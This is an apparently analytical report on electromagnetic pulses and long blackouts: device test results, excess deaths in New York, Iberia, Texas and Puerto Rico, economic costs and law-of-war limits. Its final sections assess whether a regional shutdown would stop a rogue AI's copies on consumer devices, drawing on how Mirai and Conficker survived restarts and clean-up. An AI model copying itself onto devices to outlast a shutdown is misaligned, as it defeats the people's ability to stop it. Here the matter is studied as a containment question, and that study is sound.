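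Manufacturers also protect electronics against static electricity. This protection may help against E1, because a person who walks across a carpet can be charged to several thousand volts, and the resulting spark rises about as fast as E1. But a spark strikes one point, while E1 reaches every cable at once and can produce longer surges in long cables. The EMP Commission noted that telecommunications equipment was protected against static and lightning but had not been specifically designed or tested for an electromagnetic pulse.

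A device is also more vulnerable when it is on, because its own power supply can do the damage. Savage and colleagues compare this to an effect seen in radiation tests. Many chips use pairs of transistors connected across the power supply, with only one of each pair on at a time. If a burst of radiation turns on the other, current from the supply flows straight through both and can burn them out. Switching a device off removes this danger, but a surge from a long cable can still break it.

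### What a building adds

Engineers use decibels (dB) to measure how much a wall or case weakens a field. The shielding in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(field outside ÷ field inside), so 20 dB cuts the field to a tenth and 40 dB to a hundredth. In the earlier example, 20 dB of shielding reduces the field from 50,000 to 5,000 volts per metre, and the short wire picks up 500 volts instead of 5,000.

Wood and brick block very little of the field, while the steel in reinforced concrete blocks more. An FM radio gives a rough indication of how much a building blocks, because E1 contains energy at similar frequencies. If the radio works well indoors, the walls probably let much of the pulse through too. Rooms near windows usually have less protection.

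A thick wall does not stop a surge that arrives along the power line. *A Cost-Effective Plan to Harden Existing Facilities*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *In Compliance*, lists cable entries and the power supply alongside windows and doors as places where an ordinary building may need improvement. Cables buried a metre or two underground pick up much less of the pulse than overhead ones, according to Savage and colleagues. A home at the end of an overhead line may therefore receive a larger surge than a similar home with buried cables.

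### Cars, trucks and a locomotive

In the best-known tests, the EMP Commission exposed 37 cars built between 1986 and 2002 to a simulated pulse. Engineers tested each car with the engine off and with it running, gradually raised the pulse's strength, and stopped as soon as the car showed any fault, even a temporary one.

None of the cars showed any effect from pulses when their engines were off. With the engines running, three cars stalled, and their drivers would have had to restart them. One needed repairs to its damaged dashboard electronics. Another 25 had minor faults, such as blinking dashboard lights, that needed no action from the driver. The remaining eight showed no effect even at the simulator's limit.

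The Commission ran the same tests on 18 trucks built between 1991 and 2003, from pickups to large diesel tractors. Again, the pulses had no effect when the engine was off. When the engine was running, the pulses affected 13 trucks. Three stalled, and the other ten had minor temporary faults. Two of the stalled trucks restarted immediately, and the third had to go to a garage for repair.

These results contradict the popular idea that a pulse would stop every car on the road, but they are weaker evidence about damage. The engineers stopped testing each car at its first fault, so a car whose dashboard lights blinked was never exposed to the stronger pulses that might have damaged it. The count of one damaged car is therefore a minimum. Even if the 37 cars had been a random sample, one damaged car would be consistent with a true damage rate from well under 1 percent to about 14 percent.

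A Swiss test from the 1980s shows that a large metal body does not guarantee protection. Engineers exposed an 80-ton locomotive to a simulated pulse. Important control electronics deep inside it repeatedly burned out, according to the test report, which the Commission cites.

The Commission estimated that at stronger fields, about 10 percent or more of running cars might stall or have another serious fault, which could cause crashes and traffic jams. Most of those cars would work again after a restart.

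Cars contain more computers than they did in 2002, and many are now electric and spend hours connected to the grid by a charging cable. None of the cars in these tests would have been connected to the grid. Savage and colleagues also warned that lighter, non-metallic bodies could remove some of the protection that older cars had.

### Personal computers

*Susceptibility of personal computer systems to electromagnetic pulses with double exponential character* (Camp and Garbe, 2004) describes tests at the University of Hannover on 12 personal computers, with processors ranging from the Intel 8088, introduced in 1979, to the Pentium III of 1999. The researchers removed the cases and external cables, leaving little more than a main circuit board, a processor, memory and a battery in each machine. The computers ran a simple test program, and coloured lights showed whether they were still working.

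Pulses had no effect below a certain field strength, and every pulse caused an upset above a second, higher strength. Between the two, the proportion of pulses that caused an upset rose steadily. All 12 computers followed this pattern, but newer ones failed at much weaker fields. Camp and Garbe attribute the trend to faster clocks, more transistors and smaller structures on the chips. The amount of memory and the program the computer was running made little difference.

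To study damage, researchers exposed two computers to stronger pulses and then tested the parts one at a time. The main boards failed at fields about 20 times weaker than those that destroyed the processors and memory, although the processor has by far the most transistors. The researchers do not report how many complete computers they destroyed.

The trend towards easier upset may have continued, since transistors have kept shrinking. But the study compared bare boards, and much of the comparison used pulses shorter than E1. A modern laptop in its case, with no cables attached, could withstand E1 better than an old desktop computer with several cables, even if the laptop's chips are more sensitive.

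The EMP Commission also tested servers and network equipment. Some equipment rebooted by itself, while some was permanently damaged and needed new parts, such as network cards. The Commission's published account does not include how many of each kind were tested or how many failed, so it cannot be used to estimate the effects on data centres.

### Phones, tablets and memory cards

The Commission also tested mobile phones. It concluded that enough phones would still work after a pulse for calls to surge, and expected at least four times the normal number of attempts. The phones it tested predate 2008, and the published account gives no counts for them either.

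In a 2014 study, *HPEM Tests of Communication Devices*, Adami, Joester and colleagues exposed eight smartphones and four tablets to high-power microwaves at Fraunhofer INT, a German research institute. Most of the devices ran Android, and the phones were cheap or mid-priced. The microwaves caused false touches on the screens, interrupted Wi-Fi and forced some data transfers to start over. One device broke. The short published account does not give the number of devices disrupted.

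The Polish study *Susceptibility of IT Devices to HPM Pulse* (Przesmycki and Wnuk, 2018) included newer devices. It exposed eight notebook computers and four tablets made in 2015 and 2016 to microwave pulses in a laboratory. At high enough field strengths, all 12 failed in every exposure. The published counts combine interference and damage, so it is unclear how many of the devices a restart would have fixed.

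Przesmycki and Wnuk also saved documents, images and films on hard disks, USB sticks and memory cards, then checked after each exposure whether the files were still readable. All the hard disks and USB sticks failed at least once in the strongest fields. All four SD cards, the small cards used in cameras and some phones, survived every exposure, even to fields several times stronger than the usual estimates for E1.

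The Polish study, unlike the Hannover one, found that newer equipment resisted the pulses better. The results may not conflict, because the Hannover team compared upsets in bare computers, while the Polish finding appears to be mostly about storage devices. Neither study tested enough equipment to show how age affects resistance in general.

The German and Polish results are difficult to apply to a nuclear pulse. Microwaves have short wavelengths, so they pass easily through narrow gaps and are picked up well by a phone's small internal wires. Most of E1's energy is at longer wavelengths, which a phone picks up less efficiently. The microwave tests therefore probably overstate the direct effect that E1 of the same field strength would have on a small device with no cables. They also leave out the surge that E1 could send through a charger.

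That surge may matter more than the field. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016), a scientific review, predicts that most mobile devices would survive a pulse but that a phone charging at the time would suffer damage "beyond repair". Survival is plausible for such a small device, but the claim about charging phones is too definite. The damage would depend on the size of the surge and the quality of the charger, and the review cites no test of charging phones.

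### Solar modules

Solar modules did better in tests at Sandia National Laboratories in October 2019. Bowman, Flicker and colleagues exposed eight modules to simulated E1 pulses of up to twice the peak field in the international standard for E1, and measured the modules' electrical output between pulses. None of the eight lost any function (*High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Testing of Photovoltaic Modules*, 2020).

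Bowman and colleagues tested only the solar modules, connecting them to a simple electrical load instead of an inverter, which converts a module's output into household current. If the inverter fails, a home solar system cannot supply ordinary appliances, even if every module survives. They also tested most of the modules in only one orientation.

| Test | Number and age | Kind of pulse | Upset | Damaged |
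|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMP Commission, cars | 37, built 1986–2002 | Simulated HEMP | 28, including 3 stalled engines | 1 |
| EMP Commission, trucks | 18, built 1991–2003 | Simulated HEMP | 12, including 2 stalled engines | 1 |
| Camp and Garbe, personal computers | 12, with processors from 1979 to 1999 | Several short pulses, some resembling E1 | All 12 | No count published |
| Adami and colleagues, phones and tablets | 12, tested by 2014 | Microwaves | No count published | 1 |
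| Przesmycki and Wnuk, notebooks and tablets | 12, made 2015–16 | Microwaves | All 12 affected, but upset and damage not separated | Included in the previous figure |
| Bowman and colleagues, solar modules | 8, tested in 2019 | Simulated E1 | None | None |

### The lack of recent tests

No test of current phones, laptops or servers from 2020 to 2026 appears to be public. Armed forces and manufacturers may have run such tests, but much of the research on nuclear pulses is secret. Przesmycki and Wnuk write that manufacturers are reluctant to let anyone publish how easily their products fail.

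Recent public testing in the United States has concentrated on the electricity supply. Sandia National Laboratories' *EMP Testing of UL489 Circuit Breakers*, for example, is part of a series of tests on important power station components. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the evidence on pulses and the grid for the Department of Energy and found that there, too, many sources were lacking because the tests were so old.

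The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) reports that some analysts thought limited tests had shown modern commercial equipment to be surprisingly resistant. Others replied that some of the military's tests might have been flawed or incomplete, and that smaller circuits were becoming easier to disrupt. Since then, circuits have shrunk further, but Wi-Fi and fibre-optic lines have replaced many of the metal cables that used to carry surges into homes. Without new tests, it is hard to say which change matters more.

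### Why the results do not give a regional percentage

The share of devices that a pulse would disable depends on the circumstances of each one, so the one damaged car in 37 does not show that a pulse would break about 3 percent of the cars in a region. In principle, someone could estimate this share by dividing the devices into groups by type, field strength, building, cables and whether they were on. The total share would be the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ, where wᵢ is each group's share of all the devices and pᵢ is the probability that a device in that group fails. Nobody has reliable values of p for most of these groups, and many of the values of w change from hour to hour.

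As a made-up example, suppose that a pulse would disable half of all plugged-in laptops but only 1 percent of the others. If a tenth of laptops were plugged in when it arrived, about 6 percent of all laptops would fail. If half were plugged in, about 26 percent would fail. The same pulse would then disable more than four times as many laptops at one hour as at another.

Laboratories also seldom reproduce everything a real pulse would do. They may expose a device to the field or send a surge into one of its cables, but *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) notes that few tests have combined the two. A real pulse would do both together, and could send surges through every cable at once. Laboratories also often test new equipment, while the devices in people's homes have years of wear and repairs.

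These gaps are hard to fill by calculation. Savage and colleagues write that engineers have struggled even to predict which part of a system will fail, and that their estimates of the level at which it will fail can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

Savage and colleagues therefore offer a judgment instead of a percentage, and think it unlikely that all the electronics in even a small region would suddenly stop. They expect the most trouble in unprotected modern equipment with long cables, failures in probably a small fraction of vehicles, and almost no failures in devices as small as a wristwatch. Their judgment fits the published tests but does not independently confirm them, because the same engineers had worked for the EMP Commission. It also predates most of the phones, laptops and servers now in use.

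## Deaths, illness and economic loss in long blackouts

People in a region without electricity face much the same dangers whether the power was switched off or knocked out by an electromagnetic pulse. Some die because equipment that kept them alive loses power, and others because they improvise dangerous substitutes for the lost supply. Estimates range from about 90 extra deaths in New York in 2003 to several thousand in Puerto Rico in 2017, but the largest figures also include the effects of a storm.

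### How a blackout kills

People who rely on electrical devices to breathe are the first in danger. When the power fails, patients on home ventilators or oxygen machines need a battery or a spare oxygen cylinder, and many batteries last only a few hours. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout on the New York City Healthcare Delivery System*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found that emergency calls across the city and visits to one medical centre for breathing and heart problems rose significantly. They linked the rise to failed respiratory devices.

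Tall buildings also become harder to live in almost at once. The 2003 blackout stopped lifts and the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Emergency crews carried out about 800 lift rescues. Frail people on high floors had to climb the stairs or do without water and medicine.

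Carbon monoxide poisoning usually begins on the first day, when people run generators, grills or camping stoves indoors. The gas has no smell and replaces oxygen in the blood. Candles and makeshift cooking also start fires. Carbon monoxide and fires caused four of the eight deaths officially reported in the Iberian blackout of 2025.

In extreme weather, the loss of heating or air conditioning becomes deadly within a day or so. Mobile masts begin to run out of battery power around the same time, so some people cannot call an ambulance.

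Over the next few days, patients start to miss treatment as pharmacies close and hospitals run short of generator fuel and supplies. Most people on dialysis need it about three times a week. KFF Health News' *After The Hurricane, Enduring Pain* reports that patients in Puerto Rico had no way to keep insulin cold after Hurricane Maria. Unopened insulin generally keeps for about four weeks at room temperature, but less in the heat.

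Disease from dirty water takes longer to appear because water and sewage works often have some backup power, and infections take time to spread after the pumps stop. Deaths from chronic illnesses that doctors would normally control take the longest to occur.

| Time without power | What fails | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Breathing equipment, lifts, water pumps in tall buildings | Breathing failure, exhaustion, falls |
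| First day | Heating or cooling, then some phone service | Carbon monoxide, fires, cold or heat, late ambulances |
| Two days to a week | Dialysis, refrigeration, pharmacies, hospital fuel | Kidney failure, food poisoning, untreated emergencies |
| One week to several weeks | Clean water, sewage treatment, medical supplies | Infectious disease, lack of medicine |
| Months | Routine care | Heart disease, diabetes, sepsis (a severe reaction to infection) |

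Many people face the first of these risks. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6 percent of New York City households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, or about 240,000 of the city's roughly 3.2 million households. Nationally, the US health department's emPOWER programme counts well over 2 million users of such equipment on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The count leaves out everyone with other insurance, but it includes users of electric beds and wheelchairs, so many of those counted could survive a day without power.

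### New York in 2003 and Iberia in 2025

The best evidence about the effects of blackouts alone comes from those that did not coincide with a storm or flood, such as the one that began in New York on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. Anderson and Bell (2012) built a statistical model of the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends, and compared its predictions with the number of people who died during the blackout.

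Accidental deaths were 122 percent higher than expected, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 28 to 287 percent. Deaths from disease were 25 percent higher, with an interval of 12 to 41 percent. The two increases together amounted to about 90 excess deaths. Most of these must have been from disease, because disease normally kills far more people than accidents do.

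The risk of death stayed above normal for the rest of the month, so the blackout probably did more than hasten deaths that were only days away. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists explanations researchers have suggested, including physical strain when lifts and subways stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Temperatures were also above 32°C that day, and the heat may have added to the death toll even though the model allowed for weather.

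The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 happened in mild weather. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's national system for monitoring deaths and found no excess on the day of the blackout and about 84 extra deaths on each of the next two days. The three-day excess was 147, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

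That excess could be due to chance. The researchers calculated the same three-day figure for 162 spring dates over six years, and 11 of those dates had a larger excess even though there was no national blackout. They concluded that the cause was unclear.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (range 28 to 300), an increase of 2.4 percent. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of these deaths. The study found no clear excess in Portugal. The researchers trained three models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, tested them on the first months of 2025 and used the most accurate.

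Over the full week, Spain's excess fell to 72 deaths, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Adding four ordinary days to the count also adds random variation, which could hide a real effect. The two studies give similar totals, but they don't independently confirm each other because they analyse essentially the same deaths. They also disagree about which age group suffered most. The blackout probably killed more people than the seven Spain officially counted, but nobody can say with confidence how many more.

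### Texas in February 2021

The Texas outages are a closer parallel to a deliberate shutdown, because grid operators ordered them during a severe winter storm to keep the grid from collapsing.

Svitek (2022) reported that the state's final count was 246 deaths. The state classified 148 as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible, and included people who died as late as June. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm* lists the main causes as hypothermia (158 deaths), existing illnesses that got worse (25), icy roads (22) and carbon monoxide (19). In some of the illness cases, the person died because their dialysis, oxygen or powered equipment had failed.

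BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated a much higher toll by comparing weekly deaths with a forecast based on 2015 to 2019. After subtracting COVID-19 deaths, it found 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply. This could explain much of the gap, since a doctor who certifies a heart attack may not know that the patient's home had been freezing for two days.

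Neither total separates deaths caused by the outages from deaths caused by the cold. The road deaths had little to do with electricity, while many of those who died of hypothermia might have lived if their heating had worked. KUT (2021) reported that neighbouring states had the same storm without such widespread or prolonged outages and showed no spike in deaths. This suggests that the outages were a major cause of the spike in Texas, but the comparison is rough because these states have fewer people, which makes a similar percentage rise harder to detect.

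Nursing homes provide a better comparison, because some lost power or water while others nearby did not. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-stay residents in 1,174 Texas homes. Death rates were falling everywhere as COVID-19 vaccines arrived, but they fell less in homes that had lost power or water. Two to five weeks after the storm, the difference was 0.13 percentage points a week, or roughly ten extra deaths a week among about 8,000 residents.

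The effect was clearest in homes that lost both services, where the difference was 0.60 points. The difference was not statistically significant in homes that lost only power. The homes reported their own outages but not how long they lasted, so an hour without power counted the same as three days.

*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compares Florida nursing homes that did and did not lose power after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within a week of landfall and about 10 percent more likely to die within 30 days. Because all the homes went through the same hurricane, this is better evidence about power loss than any statewide total, although the worst-hit buildings may also have been the most likely to lose power.

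### Why the estimates for Puerto Rico differ

Between Hurricane Maria in September 2017 and the end of that year, households in Puerto Rico went without electricity for an average of 84 days. The official death toll remained at 64 for months. The two best-known later estimates are 4,645 and 2,975.

The higher estimate comes from a survey. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018), Kishore, Marqués and colleagues sent interviewers to 3,299 randomly chosen households to ask who had died. The households had 9,522 members and reported 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of December. This gave an annual death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people, 62 percent above the rate for the same months of 2016, and an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths.

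The estimate's range, 793 to 8,498, was wide because households in the survey reported only 38 deaths. Each of these represented more than 300 deaths on the island, so an uncertainty of about 12 deaths in either direction (1.96 × √38) becomes nearly 4,000 for the whole population. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left in the household to respond. When Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this and for household size, the estimate rose to 5,740.

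The lower figure comes from death records. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which the island's governor commissioned, compared the 16,608 deaths recorded from September 2017 to February 2018 with the 13,633 its model predicted. The difference is 2,975, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290.

The predicted number of deaths depends on how many people were still there. About 8 percent of the population left during those months, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. The increase looks smaller without adjusting for the people who left. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) compared the six and a half months from mid-September with the same period a year earlier and found 1,650 more deaths, as reported in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*.

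The two famous numbers also cover different periods. For September to December, George Washington University estimated 2,098 excess deaths, less than half of 4,645 but well within the survey's range. The two studies are therefore consistent, and the one based on death records is much more precise. Other analyses of death records support its estimate for the first weeks. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* gives 1,085 through October, BuzzFeed News calculated 961 to 28 October with the method it used for Texas, and George Washington University estimated 1,271 for September and October.

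The number of these deaths caused by the outage is much harder to estimate, because the hurricane also blocked roads, and the average household had no running water for 68 days and no mobile phone coverage for 41. Families blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the deaths in the survey and attributed nearly a tenth directly to the hurricane. About one household in ten reported a problem with respiratory equipment that needed electricity.

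Kishore and colleagues found no significant link between remoteness and death rates, though with only 38 deaths they could easily have missed one. Remote areas waited longest for power, so they should have had higher death rates if the lack of power had been the main cause. The causes of death that Cowan and colleagues recorded fit a long breakdown in care. Compared with the year before, the risk of death rose by 18 percent for cardiovascular disease, 15 percent for diabetes and 43 percent for sepsis. Suicides rose from 104 to 142.

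| Place | Typical time without power | Excess deaths (range) | Deaths per million people | Other causes in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 (28 to 300) | 3 to 4 | Few; mild weather |
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | About 90 | 11 | Summer heat |
| Texas, 2021 | Hours to several days | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 | Severe cold, icy roads |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Weeks to months | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | About 900 | Hurricane damage, no water, blocked roads |

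Longer outages have coincided with more deaths, but the four cases also differ in weather, wealth and damage, so they can't be used to reliably estimate deaths per day of blackout. Estimating excess deaths also misses small tolls. BuzzFeed News found no clear excess when it applied this method to Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017.

### Child deaths in Iraq after 1991

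The American-led bombing of Iraq in early 1991 cut the country's electricity output to about 4 percent of its pre-war level, according to a team from Harvard University that visited that spring. Water treatment and sewage pumping depended on that electricity. The team predicted that at least 170,000 more children under five would die over the next year, mostly from infections linked to dirty water.

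A survey later that year found a serious but smaller increase. It estimated about 47,000 excess deaths among children under five between January and August 1991, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in 1992. The estimate covers the war and the uprisings that followed, so it does not isolate the effect of losing electricity.

Later estimates cover more years and include the effects of United Nations sanctions. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites widely differing figures. Blacker and colleagues estimated 380,000 to 480,000 excess deaths of young children from 1991 to 1998, while Mason and colleagues estimated no more than 68,000 from 1991 to 1996.

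Much of the dispute is about whether to trust the data. The high estimates draw on household surveys that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, carried out in 1999. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* notes that UNICEF ran them in partnership with Iraq's government, which wanted the sanctions lifted, and with local authorities in the Kurdish region. In 2017, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared the 1999 surveys with several conducted after Saddam Hussein's fall. The later surveys showed no large, lasting rise in child deaths in the 1990s, and Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that his government had manipulated the 1999 figures.

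Their case against the highest estimates is strong because the later surveys produced broadly similar results. It does not establish how many children died in the first months after the bombing, when the power and water systems were at their worst. Thousands probably did, but no study has been able to separate deaths caused by the attacks on the power system from those caused by the rest of the war.

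### What a blackout costs

Economists often estimate the cost of a blackout by multiplying the electricity customers did not receive by the value of each lost unit. This value is far higher than the price, because a factory that lacks a dollar's worth of power may lose a hundred dollars' worth of production.

The consultancy ICF used this method for the North American blackout of August 2003. It assumed that lost electricity was worth 80 to 120 times its retail price of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $7 to $11 per kilowatt-hour, and put the total cost at $7 billion to $10 billion. The joint US–Canadian task force gave a range of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States.

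The result depends almost entirely on the assumed multiple, and a multiple taken from short outages may not apply to long ones. Some costs, such as spoiled food or a ruined batch of steel, occur once, but others grow as firms run out of cash and workers move away. The insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge tried to include these slower losses in a 2015 scenario of a blackout affecting 93 million people in the north-eastern United States, with some areas waiting weeks for power. They estimated a loss of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion in economic output over five years.

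Kishore and colleagues cite $90 billion in damage from Hurricane Maria. That figure is for the destruction the hurricane caused and would have been very large even if the power had stayed on, so it should not be used as the cost of a blackout.

### Outages that last for months

No modern country has gone through a months-long nationwide blackout without outside help, so planners have to reason from shorter events. In 2011, the German parliament's office of technology assessment studied an outage of about two weeks across several German states. It expected medical care to suffer badly after the first day and to fail across much of the area within a week, even with help from elsewhere. It also expected food shops to be empty within days, and judged that after a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential goods and services throughout the region.

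In 2018, the US president's National Infrastructure Advisory Council considered an outage that would last weeks or months and affect tens of millions of people across several states. It concluded that existing plans and resources would not be enough, partly because the plans relied on help from unaffected areas. It recommended preparing households to manage without assistance for up to 14 days, rather than the three days that official advice had often suggested.

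These studies identify what would fail but do not forecast how many people would die. Food is the main uncertainty in the longest outages. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) models crop yields after a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure. Farmers would lose access to new fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. In the first year, while stocks lasted, yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once stocks ran out, yields would fall by 35 to 48 percent.

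Such losses could cause famine, and the model covers only growing the crops. People would also have to harvest, mill and transport the crops without the usual fuel and refrigeration. But the scenario is global, whereas a single region without power could still receive food from places that had it, if ports, roads and vehicles worked.

### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

The most widely repeated forecast comes from Peter Vincent Pry, who had served on the staff of the EMP Commission. In May 2014 he told a House subcommittee that an electromagnetic pulse or an extreme solar storm "could kill 9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and social collapse. He described a blackout of months or years but gave no calculation for the number of deaths.

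The 90 percent figure goes back at least to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after a pulse attack, and asked whether this was realistic. The Commission's chairman, William Graham, replied that it was in the correct range. He said the country had no experience of such a loss, but reasoned that a mostly rural economy might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. In 2017, Graham and Pry told Congress that an attack could kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year.

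Graham's figure of 30 million is a rough guess at how many people the land could feed without modern infrastructure, and it seems low. In 1900, when very few American homes had electricity, the United States had 76 million people and exported food. The same number might not survive today, since Americans in 1900 had working horses, coal-fired railways and far more farmers, but a lack of electricity alone cannot justify a figure of 30 million.

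The claim also depends on the whole country staying without power for about a year, with little repair, rationing or foreign aid, and neither the EMP Commission nor its critics have shown that a pulse would cause this. Puerto Rico's 2,975 excess deaths were about 0.09 percent of its population, a thousandth of the 90 percent forecast. But the island had fuel, food and workers from outside, and many of its people could leave, so its death toll doesn't rule out a much worse result in a nationwide collapse. A blackout of that length might well kill millions, but no published model has ever supported the 90 percent figure.

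### Civilian power in the law of war

The law of war permits some attacks on power stations. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, allows armed forces to attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. A power station that supplies an arms factory or an air defence network may meet this test even if it also supplies homes.

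An attacker must still take precautions to limit civilian harm, and must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Protocol specially protects nuclear power stations, dams, and things civilians need to survive, such as drinking water systems. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts many of these rules as binding custom.

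Lawyers disagree about how much of the later harm an attacker has to count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that attackers must consider indirect effects they can reasonably foresee, which could include deaths after water pumps stop. Under the narrower standard in the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, commanders should consider patients likely to die very soon after an attack because a connected hospital loses power, but not more remote harm. Many of the slow deaths researchers counted in Puerto Rico might not weigh against an attack under this standard.

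Courts and tribunals have assessed attacks on power systems case by case. In 2005, most members of a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia found that Ethiopia had lawfully bombed an Eritrean power station, because the station was meant to supply a port with a naval base. In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military and defence officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system in the winter of 2022–23. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the officials were responsible for attacks on civilian objects, and that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive where a site might have been a lawful target. None of the four has stood trial.

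Disabling an entire region would be very hard to justify under these rules, because the Protocol forbids attacks that strike military and civilian objects without distinction. But the law of war applies only in armed conflict, so if a government cut off its own people in peacetime to stop an AI system, human rights law and its own constitution would apply instead. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights in a public emergency, but not the right to life.

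## Whether an outage or a pulse would stop software copied onto consumer devices

A blackout long enough to kill hundreds or thousands of people would leave nearly all the files on the region's devices intact. Its effect on copied software therefore depends mostly on what the copies do when the power returns and how many are outside the region. Nobody has tried such a shutdown against a rogue AI, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary malware, which has survived many years of restarts, power cuts and clean-up campaigns.

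### One copy during and after an outage

A home computer that loses power while running an AI model still has the weights, the software that runs them and any saved instructions on its drive. When the power returns, routers and security cameras usually switch on automatically, while most laptops stay off until someone presses the power button. Once the computer is on, the model restarts if the computer is set to start it automatically. Otherwise, the copy does nothing until a person or another program opens it. Someone could also move a copy from a phone too weak to run it to a stronger machine.

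A pulse might break the device, but the copy could still survive, as the files on SD cards did in the Polish microwave tests. If the owner moves the intact drive from a broken computer to a new one, the copy moves too. A backup drive stored in a drawer, switched off with no cables attached, is probably among the devices least likely to be damaged.

Researchers have measured how infected computers come back online after a disaster. Many of these computers send traffic to random internet addresses, and a monitoring project in San Diego records what reaches a large block of unused addresses. Dainotti, Ammann and colleagues used these records in *Extracting Benefit from Harm* to study the February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. On weekdays before the earthquake, traffic arrived from more than 140 local addresses an hour at the busiest times. That peak fell to just over 100 in the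 24 hours after the earthquake and took about a week to recover, as crews restored power to the city.

Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet for more than five days that January, and the number of addresses sending this traffic returned to its earlier level after service resumed. After the much stronger earthquake in northern Japan in March, the number had still not recovered more than a week later. Dainotti and colleagues note that a disaster could reduce the traffic for longer if it destroyed computers and their owners bought new ones. Their method cannot distinguish a computer without power from one without a connection. It also counts addresses instead of machines, so it does not prove that the same computers came back online.

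### Mirai and Conficker

Mirai should have been among the easiest malicious programs for an outage to stop, because it ran only in working memory and restarting a device removed it. It spread in 2016 through home routers, security cameras and video recorders, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, with the total at first doubling every 75 minutes. The number of infected devices then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the autumn, reached 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Owners must have restarted many of these devices during those months, and others must have lost power. But a restarted device still had the same weakness, and thousands of other infected devices were searching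 for vulnerable ones.

Brazil had 49,340 Mirai infections on 21 September 2016, more than any other country and 15 percent of the total. A nationwide blackout would have cleared most of those devices but left the 85 percent of infections in other countries running. The remaining infected devices could have begun reinfecting Brazil's as soon as the power returned. Since Mirai had taken 20 hours to infect a larger number from almost nothing, it would probably have made up the loss within a day or so.

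Network companies appear to have done much more to reduce Mirai than restarts did. Between September and February, infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some operators acted against it. They think Mirai's fall from its November peak is best explained by Deutsche Telekom repairing the software on its customers' routers. A company can make such repairs remotely only while the routers have power and a connection.

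Conficker, which began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, saved itself on the drive and started whenever the computer did, so a power cut only paused it. By early 2009, a group of companies and researchers had taken control of most of the internet addresses where infected computers looked for instructions. Conficker's creators lost control of most of the infected computers and later abandoned them, but the software remained on the computers.

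The infected computers kept contacting these addresses, so researchers could track the clean-up. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) followed it in 62 countries until September 2014 and found that nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. After its peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, removing 99 percent of infections takes about ten years.

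| | Mirai | Conficker |
|---|---|---|
| Main devices | Home routers, cameras, video recorders | Windows computers |
| Effect of a restart | Removed it until the device caught it again | None; it started with the computer |
| Measured infections | Up to 600,000 in November 2016; about 100,000 three months later | Nearly a million after six years |
| What reduced it | Probably repairs and other action by network companies | Slow clean-up and replacement of old computers |

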